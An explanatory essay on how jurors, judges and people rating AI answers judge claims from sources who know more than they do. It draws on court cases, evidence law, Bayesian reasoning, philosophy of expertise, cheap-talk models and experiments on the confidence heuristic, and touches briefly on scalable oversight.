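# How non-experts and judges evaluate claims from people and AI systems that know more than they do

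## The problem of judging a source that knows more

People often have to decide whether to believe someone who knows far more about a subject than they do. Patients do this with doctors, voters with economists, judges and jurors with expert witnesses, and a growing number of people with AI systems. Philosophers, psychologists and legal scholars have studied how well people judge such claims when they lack the knowledge to check them directly. Much of the evidence comes from courtrooms, where the law requires jurors to reach a decision.

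In April 2018 a Pennsylvania jury spent a full day listening to two toxicologists contradict each other at Bill Cosby's retrial for sexual assault. A central question was what drug Cosby had given the complainant in 2004 and how it had affected her, and each side had called its own expert. The jurors had no means of testing what either witness told them, but, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) noted, they would have to decide which expert to believe, "if either".

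A San Diego jury faced a similar choice in 2007, and in this case later tests gave a good indication of who was right. Cynthia Sommer was on trial for poisoning her husband Todd, a 23-year-old Marine sergeant who died in 2002. Doctors had attributed his death to a heart arrhythmia, but a military laboratory later reported arsenic in his liver and kidneys, at 1,020 times the normal level in the liver according to CBS News' *Woman Cleared Of Poisoning Marine Husband*. Al Poklis, a toxicologist, testified for the defence that blood carries a lethal dose of arsenic to every organ, so finding it in only two suggested a testing error. He added that the laboratory mostly tested water and soil. The medical examiner, Glenn Wagner, took the same results as proof of acute poisoning. He told CBS News for *An Invisible Enemy* (2009) that a strong young man could walk about with a high level of arsenic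 in his body.

A juror could follow both arguments but could not check their premises, which concerned whether arsenic spreads to all tissues and how long a healthy body can hold out against it. The jury convicted Sommer after three days. A judge then ordered a new trial because her lawyer had defended her inadequately, according to Warden's *Cynthia Sommer*. Before it began, prosecutors sent stored tissue to an outside laboratory, which found no arsenic. *Arsenic and Old Chemistry* (Caudill, 2009) reports that the neutral experts from Quebec who ran the tests called the original pattern "physiologically improbable". Poklis had told the first jury much the same thing. By the time prosecutors dropped the charge, Sommer had spent 876 days in jail.

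### What a good evaluation is

The Sommer jury needed to believe the sound claim more than the unsound one. Discrimination is the degree to which an evaluator does this. Trusting experts less would not have helped, because a juror who distrusted every toxicologist would have discounted the laboratory's report and Poklis equally. General scepticism lowers belief in sound and unsound claims alike and does not change discrimination.

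Suppose three jurors each hear 100 expert claims, of which 50 are sound. Anna believes 40 of the sound claims and 30 of the unsound ones. Ben judged claims as Anna does until he heard a lecture on junk science. He now believes 30 sound claims and 20 unsound ones. Carla has learned to spot one common laboratory error, and she believes 40 sound claims and 20 unsound ones.

| Juror | Belief in sound claims | Belief in unsound claims | Discrimination (the gap) | Right answers out of 100 |
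|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60 |
| Ben | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 60 |
| Carla | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 70 |

Ben now accepts ten fewer unsound claims, but he also rejects ten more sound ones, so the lecture seems to have worked only if we ignore the sound claims. Whether his caution helps depends on how many claims are sound. If 80 of the 100 are, Anna gets 72 right and Ben gets 60. If only 20 are, Anna gets 48 right and Ben still gets 60. Carla does better than both in either case. Experimenters who present only weak testimony, and find that a warning lowers belief in it, therefore cannot tell whether the warning makes people respond like Ben or like Carla. They need a second group that hears sound testimony with the same warning.

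Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated toxicologist says she is 90 percent sure, she is right about nine times in ten. Calibration alone does not make a source useful, because someone who answers "fifty-fifty" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes, but gives listeners no information about which ones. Calibration also requires feedback, and forensic experts may get the wrong kind. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) retells a story from the federal judge Jed Rakoff, who in 2008 asked a firearms examiner for his method's error rate. The examiner judged his accuracy by whether juries had believed him, and said the rate was zero because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted."

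How far a piece of evidence should move a listener is a matter of arithmetic, at least in principle. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes one line when the probabilities are written as odds:

odds on the claim after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds on the claim before it

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a firearms match, it can be estimated from examiners' error rate. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president found only one well-designed study of the accuracy of firearms examination. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) gives the estimated error rate as 1 in 66. Assuming this is the rate of false matches and, for simplicity, that examiners never miss a true one, a declared match is 66 times more probable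 if the suspect's gun fired the cartridge than if another gun did. A juror who began with odds of 1 to 10 that it was the suspect's gun should move to 6.6 to 1, a probability of about 87 percent.

Rakoff's examiner claimed an error rate of zero, which would have made the same juror certain. Ordinary people's estimates are closer to zero than to the measured rate. In a survey that Koehler cites, median estimates of the chance of error ran from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. Even the higher of these rates, 1 in 100,000, would give odds of 10,000 to 1 in the firearms example. Koehler also gave 322 jury-eligible Americans three false statements about the scientific testing behind forensic methods, and 64 percent believed all three.

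The same reasoning applies to the fact that an expert has testified. Each side at a trial chooses its own witness and will not call one who disagrees with it. If the defence could have found a toxicologist to dispute the arsenic whether or not there was any, the fact that he testified has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not change a juror's mind. A juror learns only from things that tend to differ between experts who are right and experts who are wrong. Some of these are in the argument itself. Others are indirect cues, which are signs of reliability other than the content of the claim, such as credentials, confidence, a track record or the agreement of other experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman grouped the evidence available to a novice into five sources, and the strength of each depends on its likelihood ratio.

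### How expert testimony reaches an American jury

In American courts, a judge first decides whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough for the jury to hear, a task known as gatekeeping.

For most of the twentieth century, the usual test for admitting scientific evidence came from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision in which a federal appeals court refused to admit the result of an early lie detector. The court held that the principle behind such evidence must have gained general acceptance in its field. A judge can apply *Frye* by finding out what specialists think of the science, without understanding it. The test would probably have helped John Hendrickson, whom New York State hanged in 1854 after a young scientist named Salisbury testified that he had detected a plant poison in the body of Hendrickson's wife. In Caudill's account, hardly any other scientist would defend Salisbury's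 chemistry.

General acceptance helps less when an expert applies a known method badly. In 1859 Alfred Swaine Taylor, an English toxicologist whose textbooks warned against reading too much into ambiguous results, reported arsenic in the case of Thomas Smethurst based on a single test. The jury convicted Smethurst. The copper gauze Taylor had used turned out to contain arsenic itself, and Smethurst received a pardon.

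The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts in 1993, though several states still use a version of it. The case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, concerned a morning-sickness drug and birth defects. Under *Daubert* the trial judge has to examine the expert's reasoning, and the Court offered a list of things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has done so;
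- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards and controls govern its use;
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it.

The list is neither complete nor binding, and many judges could not explain some of its items when researchers asked them. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to all experts, including those who rely on experience rather than science.

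Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now carries these requirements. Under the current text, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that calls a qualified expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. Taylor's gauze would have failed the fourth requirement. The drafting committee worked for six years on the latest amendment, as its reporter recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Many courts had been passing questions about an expert's factual basis or use of a method straight to the jury, which the committee considered a misreading of the rule.

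Even so, the standard for admitting expert testimony is deliberately low. According to the committee's notes in the U.S. Code, a party must show that its expert's testimony is reliable but need not show that it is correct, and a ruling that one expert is reliable does not make a contradicting expert unreliable. If two toxicologists use accepted methods and disagree, the jury will normally hear both. For such cases, the *Daubert* Court regarded cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible" evidence.

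This trust is hard to square with the committee's reasons for gatekeeping. In 2023 it defended the practice by arguing that jurors may lack the knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods, or to notice when a conclusion goes further than the methods allow. Jurors who lack that knowledge will also have trouble judging a cross-examination about those methods. Skene thinks the difficulty is worst when the method consists of an examiner's own judgment, because lawyers can't inspect that judgment from outside, and jurors then rely on their preconceptions and on how confident the witness seems. He recommends giving jurors error rates from well-designed studies, in terms a layperson can use. At Sommer's trial, the jury convicted even though the opposing expert had identified the same flaw that later tests pointed to. That is only one verdict, and the jurors may also have been influenced by extensive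 testimony about the widow's breast surgery and sex life, which they could understand without knowing any chemistry.

The rules have another gap because Rule 702 applies to witnesses, and a party may offer an AI system's output without a human expert to answer for it. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules listed this as one of two problems that AI poses for evidence law in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). The committee had published a draft Rule 707 that would have applied the same reliability test to such output, but by May 2026 it had decided not to advance the draft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Solum, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He would treat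 the chatbot's statement as hearsay, as the law already does when a witness repeats what another person said.

### People who rate AI systems

People who rate the answers of AI systems are in a position much like a juror's. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with human feedback. In the common form of this training, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The larger the difference between two scores, the more likely it is that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores.

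This procedure relies entirely on the rater to favour true answers. Raters' approval goes with truth when they can recognise a wrong answer. Otherwise, training rewards whatever wins their approval, including errors that read well. The firearms examiner who counted convictions as successes was relying on the same kind of signal. General scepticism doesn't help, because a rater who thinks equally less of every answer still picks the same one from each pair, and the training data stay the same. Scepticism changes what the model learns only if the rater doubts some answers more than others.

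Developers can avoid this difficulty where a computer can check the work, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass tests. Much of what people ask for cannot be checked this way. Current systems produce derivations, analyses and plans that most raters could not have written and cannot verify by reading. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an explanation can be plausible without describing how the system arrived at its answer, so asking the system to explain itself helps only partly.

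Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. One family of methods splits a hard question into easier ones that a person can answer. In another, called debate, two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Zhang and colleagues use a single system. The person can ask for details and check them one at a time, and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. Zhang and colleagues set separate limits on the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one, and they show that there is a trade-off between the two.

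Suppose, for example, that an organiser receives a long conference schedule in which 5 percent of the entries clash with the room bookings. She checks 60 entries at random and rejects the schedule at the first clash she finds. She will accept this faulty schedule less than 5 times in 100. But if she wrongly sees a clash in one entry in 200, she will also reject a faultless schedule about 26 times in 100. Checking more entries would make the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The method also depends on knowing how likely each check is to expose an error, which is easy to work out for a schedule but much harder for, say, a medical argument. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a second language model took the person's role, so the results do not show how reliably people carry out the checks.

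### What each kind of evidence can show

Measuring discrimination requires knowing which claims were sound, and real trials seldom provide that knowledge. Sommer's case is unusual because a naval hospital had kept 31 tissue samples for years. Some doubt remains even there. The district attorney said nobody knew how preservation in wax had affected the samples, and in 2009 Todd Sommer's death was still officially a homicide. Court records can show which experts judges admitted and which side won, but they usually can't show whether the judge or the jury was right, so treating verdicts as the truth repeats the firearms examiner's mistake.

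In a mock trial, the researcher writes the testimony and can put a flaw in one version and leave it out of another, so the researcher knows whether the claim is true, or at least how good the evidence for it is. But mock trials lack realism, because participants often read a summary instead of hearing days of testimony, may not deliberate, and don't decide whether anyone goes to prison. Surveys such as Koehler's measure what people believe before any expert has spoken, which affects their starting odds, but not how they respond to a particular witness. Medical records involve real stakes, and whether patients recover sometimes provides a real answer. However, sicker patients may choose different doctors, so a difference in recovery may reflect the patients more than the choice.

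Theory can show what a cue could reveal under stated conditions, for instance that a second expert who merely repeats the first adds nothing. Experiments are needed to test whether people use the cue that way. Experiments with AI advisers mostly use questions whose answers the researchers already know, and some create the knowledge gap artificially by letting the AI read a text that the human judge cannot see. Researchers can therefore score every verdict, but they have to infer how people would judge the hardest claims, those no available human can check, from how they judge easier ones.

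## Theory: what a non-expert can and cannot check

In one of Plato's early dialogues, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that laypeople rely on experts blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that laypeople can have other reasons, based on what they know about the expert rather than the subject. Someone who knows no chemistry might still learn that a toxicologist has a financial stake in the answer, or that his earlier findings held up.

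Goldman asks what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or too little confidence in her opinion to test the experts against it, as scientists often do with their colleagues. She also has to decide before she could become an expert herself. Goldman lists five sources of evidence she can use, each of which requires some prior knowledge: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

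### What a novice must know to use each source

To judge an argument on its merits, a novice has to know whether its premises are true and how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks novices seldom know this, because only a specialist can check many of the premises. He suggests that they watch how the experts debate instead. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. A novice can notice a missing reply without much knowledge, but she can't easily tell a good reply from a bad one that sounds good. Goldman warns that well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. In *Experts*, Grundmann gives debating skill no substantial weight, because a quack may debate as well as a real expert.

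Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. She can check some of an expert's past claims without sharing the expertise, because some claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can also see whether a repaired engine runs or a treated patient recovers. An expert who keeps picking the right answer from thousands of possible ones is unlikely to be just lucky.

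Many track records are hard to interpret. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a driver's brake pads. The driver can tell that the new pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. A novice also has to know how hard the past questions were. In *Track Records*, Huang points out that a top scientist may have a poor record because she takes on only extremely difficult problems. A juror usually can't look up a witness's record.

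An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap may exist because companies choose to fund research on their most promising drugs. A novice therefore needs to know both who paid and how much the payment affected the result. Knowing who paid helps less when both experts have something to gain, as paid witnesses usually do, or when a whole field exaggerates its findings to attract funding.

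A credential is a report from other experts that someone has mastered their methods and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. It is only as reliable as those experts, so the novice must know which institutions to trust. Goldman thinks the novice can sometimes work this out from results. If a group of engineers has landed a spacecraft on the moon, the people they trained probably learned some of what they know. A credential also doesn't guarantee that an expert's present opinion is sound. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

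### When agreement counts as evidence

To use the agreement of other experts, a novice has to know how they came to agree. Suppose she starts with even odds on a claim, and five experts endorse it. Each is right two times in three, so each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the experts reached their opinions independently, she can multiply the five ratios, and her odds should rise to 32 to 1.

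If one expert studied the question and the other four repeat him, her odds should rise only to 2 to 1. The four would have endorsed the claim whether it was true or false, so their endorsements each have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Goldman proves this for two experts, X and Y, who both endorse a claim. The likelihood ratio of the two endorsements together is the product of two fractions:

(chance that X endorses the claim if it is true ÷ chance that X endorses it if it is false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

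If Y follows X blindly, both chances in the second bracket are 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80 or 40 percent of the time, as long as he is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds support for the claim only if he is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false.

Partly dependent experts fall in between. Suppose each of the four colleagues copies the first expert half the time and otherwise judges independently, and is then right two times in three. If the first expert is right, the probability that a colleague agrees with him is 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3), or 5/6. If he is wrong, it is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3), or 2/3. The likelihood ratio of each colleague's agreement is 5/6 ÷ 2/3, or 1.25, and the odds after all five endorsements are 2 × 1.25⁴, or about 4.9 to 1.

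| How the other four experts formed their opinions | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| By copying the first expert half the time | 4.9 to 1 | 83% |
| By always copying the first expert | 2 to 1 | 67% |

A minority can therefore have the better evidence. If two independent experts support a claim and ten oppose it, but nine of the ten are repeating the tenth, the odds favour the claim by 2 to 1.

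Experts' opinions can also be dependent when no expert has copied another. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines that Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people judge it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the others say it is male, it is equally likely to be either, because the others all used the same method. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if it could have been predicted with certainty from the earlier ones. By this standard, ten toxicologists who all rely on the same laboratory report provide much less evidence than ten who each ran a test. AI models that make the same errors raise a similar problem.

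Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, offers a qualified defence of counting experts. He accepts that it is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add something and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument that a follower's opinion could count, because someone who copies an answer may first have checked that its author is reliable.

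Suppose a novice thinks an expert is equally likely to be good (right 80 percent of the time) or guessing (right 50 percent of the time). The expert's endorsement of a claim then has a likelihood ratio of 65 ÷ 35, or about 1.9. If she learns that a colleague who follows only good experts has adopted the expert's opinion, the ratio rises to 80 ÷ 20, or 4, even though the colleague never studied the question. This fits Goldman's formula, because such a colleague is more likely to agree when the claim is true. The formula does not show how many real followers choose their experts this carefully, and a novice may have no way of finding out.

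Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people see what others have chosen and sensibly set aside their own evidence. Suppose the five experts in the table announce their opinions in turn, and the first two endorse the claim on their own evidence. The odds are now 4 to 1. If the third expert's evidence points the other way, it halves the odds to 2 to 1, so she endorses the claim anyway. The fourth and fifth experts would also endorse it whatever their own evidence. All five agree and nobody has been careless, but the odds are still 4 to 1. If each expert had written down an opinion before hearing the others, five endorsements would have raised the odds to 32 to 1. Experiments can test whether people allow for this dependence.

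### Whether novices can judge experts at all

The legal scholar Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that non-expert judges and jurors can't choose between scientific experts on adequate grounds. Courts call scientists because judges and jurors lack the knowledge to decide a question themselves. When the scientists disagree, judges and jurors would need that same knowledge to assess the science directly. General tests of reasoning, such as looking for contradictions, seldom settle the disagreement, because competent experts on both sides avoid obvious mistakes. Demeanour is an especially poor guide where lawyers pay high prices for witnesses with the right manner. The experts' credentials are often equal, and a non-expert may not know which credentials matter.

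Brewer concludes that the choice is arbitrary even when it happens to be correct. He also makes a legal argument, based on a norm he calls intellectual due process. Under this norm, according to *No Need to Toss a Coin*, an article on conflicting scientific testimony, a decision without adequate grounds in knowledge also lacks legal justification. Brewer would prefer to give such decisions to people with both legal authority and scientific training.

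Goldman sets a lower standard. He asks only whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert somewhat more than the other. Several weak cues can together provide that reason. If an expert's better track record and lack of financial interest each have a likelihood ratio of 2, and the two cues are independent, they move a juror from even odds to 4 to 1 in that expert's favor, though this may not be enough for a conviction.

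Levy's objection applies even to this lower standard, because a novice has to know what the likelihood ratios are. He accepts that Goldman's five sources provide real evidence and that people use them, but he argues that using them well in a lasting dispute takes expertise. His best example is independence. Scientists have to rely on one another, and a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. The healthy amount of reliance differs between fields, and outsiders don't know what it is. So when climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, a novice can't answer them by counting scientists. The sceptics also have distinguished allies, such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

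Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts make confident judgments outside their own field. Trespassing experts are usually less reliable than the specialists, and Levy expects a novice who decides between specialists to do no better than the trespassers. In his view, people use Goldman's sources to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts an institution, whether a major university or a climate-sceptic institute, will trust the people who work there. If that person started by trusting the wrong institution, checking credentials more carefully won't help. Levy would rather change the environment, for instance by giving more reliable news sources a wider reach.

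The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful, arguing in 2011 that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can usually work out which scientists to believe. They can first rank speakers by expertise, from people with a first degree in the subject, through those with doctorates and active researchers, to winners of major awards. They can also look for signs of dishonesty or irresponsibility, such as misrepresenting opponents, picking only favourable evidence or avoiding peer review. Finally, they can check whether the most qualified people agree. According to *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023), Anderson applied these criteria to climate change and found that a layperson could see that deniers avoid peer review and do not argue rationally with their critics.

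Anderson's signs of dishonesty partly answer Levy's argument, because some of them take little expertise to check. A reader can compare a quotation with the original without knowing any climate science. But Grundmann points out that although finding dishonesty is a reason to distrust an expert, finding none does not show that someone is an expert, since many non-experts are honest too. Anderson's criteria would therefore have been of limited use to the Sommer jury if both of its experts were qualified and sincere. The criteria also depend on laypeople applying them fairly. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo complain that philosophers who follow Goldman assume novices are competent and unbiased. The evidence they review suggests that people do consider past performance and majority opinion when they judge a message, but that whole groups systematically depart from this.

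Grundmann prefers that novices rely on scientific consensus. A novice must know who the experts are before she can count them, so to avoid circularity he has her treat members of the scientific community as experts by default, because science normally selects people through training, open competition and criticism. He thinks she should withdraw this trust if she learns that the selection has failed, as it did under Lysenkoism, the Soviet campaign against genetics. Levy would reply that it can take an expert to notice such a failure.

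Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, proposes something similar for courts. He argues that *Daubert* requires judges and jurors to make expert judgments they are not competent to make. He would abandon it and have them ask what the expert community believes. This would help most with general questions. Toxicologists may have a settled view on how arsenic spreads through the body, but they are unlikely to have one on whether a laboratory contaminated a particular sample.

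All these proposals work better if experts are good at recognising one another, and Huang used a computer model to study when they are. In the model, scientists try to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and each tosses it once per round. Some are better at learning from the results, and all of them can see exactly how accurate everyone's past predictions have been. When the scientists rated one another but formed their beliefs alone, the most highly regarded soon tended to be the most accurate.

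In a second version, many of the scientists also moved their beliefs towards those of colleagues with the best records. The community's average accuracy fell, and a scientist's standing became a much weaker sign of accuracy. Some scientists had good early records through luck, and others adopted their opinions. Once everyone believed nearly the same thing, further predictions did little to distinguish the better scientists from the worse. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to one another.

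The result depends on how scientists learn whom to trust. Huang notes that a similar model in which they learn this slowly has a much better outcome. Still, the result gives a novice a reason to ask when a field's leading figures earned their reputations, and whether their colleagues had formed their own opinions by then.

### Why advisers shade what they report

The experts discussed so far report what they believe. Economists have also studied advisers who choose their words to influence the listener's decision. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that when an adviser knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different decision, the listener can't learn everything the adviser knows, even if both are perfectly rational.

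Suppose a roof needs anywhere from 0 to 100 hours of work, with every figure equally likely. The owner wants to pay for exactly the hours it needs, and the roofer would like her to pay for 10 more. If she believed his figures, he would add 10 hours. If she subtracted 10 to correct for this, he would add 20. She therefore can't rely on any exact figure he gives.

The owner can rely on a vaguer report. Suppose the roofer says only "small job" or "large job", and she pays for 15 hours or 65 hours in response. If the roof needs 30 hours, he would like to sell 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which he says. He prefers 15 and says "small" if it needs less than 30, and he prefers 65 and says "large" if it needs more. Her responses are sensible too, because jobs under 30 hours average 15 and jobs over 30 average 65. She learns something, but much less than he knows. The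 further apart their interests are, the less she can learn, and if he wanted to sell 25 or more extra hours, she could learn nothing.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that an adviser who only wants to look competent will usually not tell the truth. In the model, the adviser receives some evidence and makes a report. Her audience later finds out the truth and thinks better of her if she was right.

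Suppose an analyst's evidence about a new drug points the right way two times in three. Everyone starts out 80 percent sure that the drug is safe (odds of 4 to 1). Her evidence suggests that it is dangerous, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, so she still thinks the drug is probably safe. If she reports danger, she will probably turn out to be wrong and look incompetent, so she reports that it is safe. She would have said the same if her evidence had been favourable. Her report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the audience doesn't learn of evidence that should have halved its odds.

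If everyone had started out 60 percent sure of safety, the same evidence would have made danger more likely than not, and she would have reported it. With evidence of this quality, she reports honestly only if the starting probability is between one third and two thirds. Better evidence widens this range. An expert is least likely to report surprising evidence when her audience is already fairly sure of the answer.

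Allowing finer reports than the two in this example doesn't generally solve the problem. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, except in special cases, experts who care about their reputation can't credibly pass on everything they know. In their main examples, experts are tempted to shade their reports towards what the audience expects, because an extreme report makes them look poorly informed. Experts who know how good they are may exaggerate instead, if the audience expects them to state their overall conclusion and not just their evidence. Adding more experts doesn't remove these incentives, at least when their evidence is independent and each cares about seeming able rather than winning a contest.

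Several experts may therefore give the expected answer, and their agreement may add little even if they don't copy one another. They have an incentive to give that answer because audiences build track records by checking whether experts turned out to be right.

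## Experiments on advice: confidence as a sign of knowledge

An adviser who sounds sure may know a great deal, or may only want the listener to think so. Economists' models show when advisers have reason to distort what they report, but not how real listeners respond. Psychologists have studied listeners' responses by varying how confident an adviser sounds separately from how often the adviser is right. Much of their work concerns the confidence heuristic, the habit of treating more confident sources as more accurate. This habit helps listeners tell true claims from false ones only if confident claims are right more often.

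### When nobody has a reason to exaggerate

Thomas and McFadyen, who introduced the heuristic in 1995, showed mathematically that it lets two people share information efficiently if they want the same outcome and each speaks as confidently as the evidence warrants. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people behave this way. Pairs of students had to say which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. They did not know that their targets differed slightly. One student's target was close in size to one of the shapes, while the other's was midway between them and so didn't help. Each student earned 40 pence if both chose the shape that the better evidence favoured, 20 pence if both chose the other, and nothing if they disagreed, so neither could gain by bluffing.

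The student with the better evidence persuaded the partner on 86 percent of trials, and the student with the weaker evidence did so on only 8 percent. In another experiment, pairs who could only exchange instant messages did as well as pairs who talked face to face, so tone of voice and facial expression were not essential. Students with good evidence suggested an answer first 73 percent of the time. But students who often answered first also tended to get their way when their evidence was poor, so partners could mistake a quick guess for knowledge.

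Pulford and colleagues had also given the shapes to students working alone. With good evidence, students were right 90.5 percent of the time, and their average confidence was 88 percent when right and 67 percent when wrong. With useless evidence, they were right 53 percent of the time, which is about chance, and were slightly more confident when wrong (76 percent) than when right (72 percent). Confidence was therefore a good guide to which of two students knew more. But a listener who heard only from a student with useless evidence, and believed the average stated confidence of about 74 percent, would put the odds that the student was right at nearly 3 to 1, when they were about even.

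Confidence is often only weakly related to accuracy, and sometimes not related at all, according to earlier research reviewed in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013). Poor feedback is one likely reason. Police officers, for instance, grow more confident with experience that they can spot lies, but they seldom get clear and prompt information about who was lying.

Confidence can also mislead when many people share the same error. In the ten studies behind *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response* (2024), the more confident people were in a choice between two answers, the more likely they were to repeat it and the more likely others were to make the same choice, even where the confident answers tended to be wrong. If most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, someone's confidence in that answer helps predict what others will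 say, but it doesn't indicate that the answer is right.

### Two explanations of why confidence persuades

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), by Paul Price and Eric Stone, reports the best-known test of the heuristic. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other leaned the same way on every stock but gave more extreme estimates, such as 80 percent where the first said 65. Both called 18 of the 24 stocks correctly. Two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In one of the three experiments, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought each had made.

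The students may have preferred the overconfident adviser because they counted how often each adviser came closer to what happened, not because they used confidence as a shortcut. His estimate was closer on all 18 stocks that both advisers called correctly and further away on the other six. To see that his estimates were too extreme, students would have had to compare them with his success rate over many stocks.

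Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues proposed a different explanation, the calibration hypothesis. It holds that listeners find a confident source persuasive because they initially assume the source is well calibrated, but they drop that assumption when they see it make confident errors. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments in which an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. After an error, the hesitant witness could seem more credible than the confident one.

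Under Bayes' rule, a confident error should lower a listener's trust in a witness more than a tentative error does. Suppose a listener thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that a witness is well calibrated rather than right only half the time, however confident he is. If the witness is 95 percent sure and turns out to be wrong, the error has a probability of 5 percent if he is well calibrated and 50 percent if he isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1/10, so the odds fall to 0.4 to 1. If he had been only 60 percent sure, the ratio would be 40/50, and the odds would fall only to 3.2 to 1.

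Both hypotheses predict that confidence will persuade a listener who knows nothing else about the source. Their predictions differ once the listener can see the source's errors. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, found that people choosing between two witnesses to a car accident favoured the well-calibrated one. Price and Stone's students had also received feedback, yet most preferred the overconfident adviser.

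### Guessing weights from photographs

Sah and colleagues designed two experiments to settle the conflict. In the first, 184 participants, nearly all students, estimated the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. For each photograph, they assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound intervals between 90 and 230 pounds. They then heard from an adviser who they were told had seen the whole body, and could revise their estimates. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

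Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. Two advisers stated an average confidence of 95 percent, and the other two averaged 30 percent. Within each pair, one adviser was right about all of the first five photographs and the other was wrong about each by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every adviser gave correct advice without stating confidence, and participants received no feedback.

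Sah and colleagues measured influence as the share of the distance to the advice that a participant's estimate moved. If a participant first guesses 150 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 171, she has moved 21 of the 30 pounds, a score of 0.7. On the last five photographs, participants whose adviser had been right earlier scored 0.84 on average, compared with 0.54 for those whose adviser had been wrong. The adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference.

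Confidence did affect how participants rated their advisers on qualities such as competence and reliability. The confident adviser received a higher average rating than the hesitant one when both were accurate (4.00 versus 3.67), but a lower one when both were inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84). This supports the calibration hypothesis, though the test was easy. A well-calibrated adviser who was 95 percent sure each time would be wrong five times in a row only about 3 times in 10 million, so participants could notice the miscalibration without keeping careful count.

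The second experiment varied how easily participants could learn whether their adviser was right. It had 377 participants and five photographs, and each adviser was again either always right or always wrong. After each photograph, some participants received free feedback on their adviser, some received none, and others could buy it for one lottery ticket. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets.

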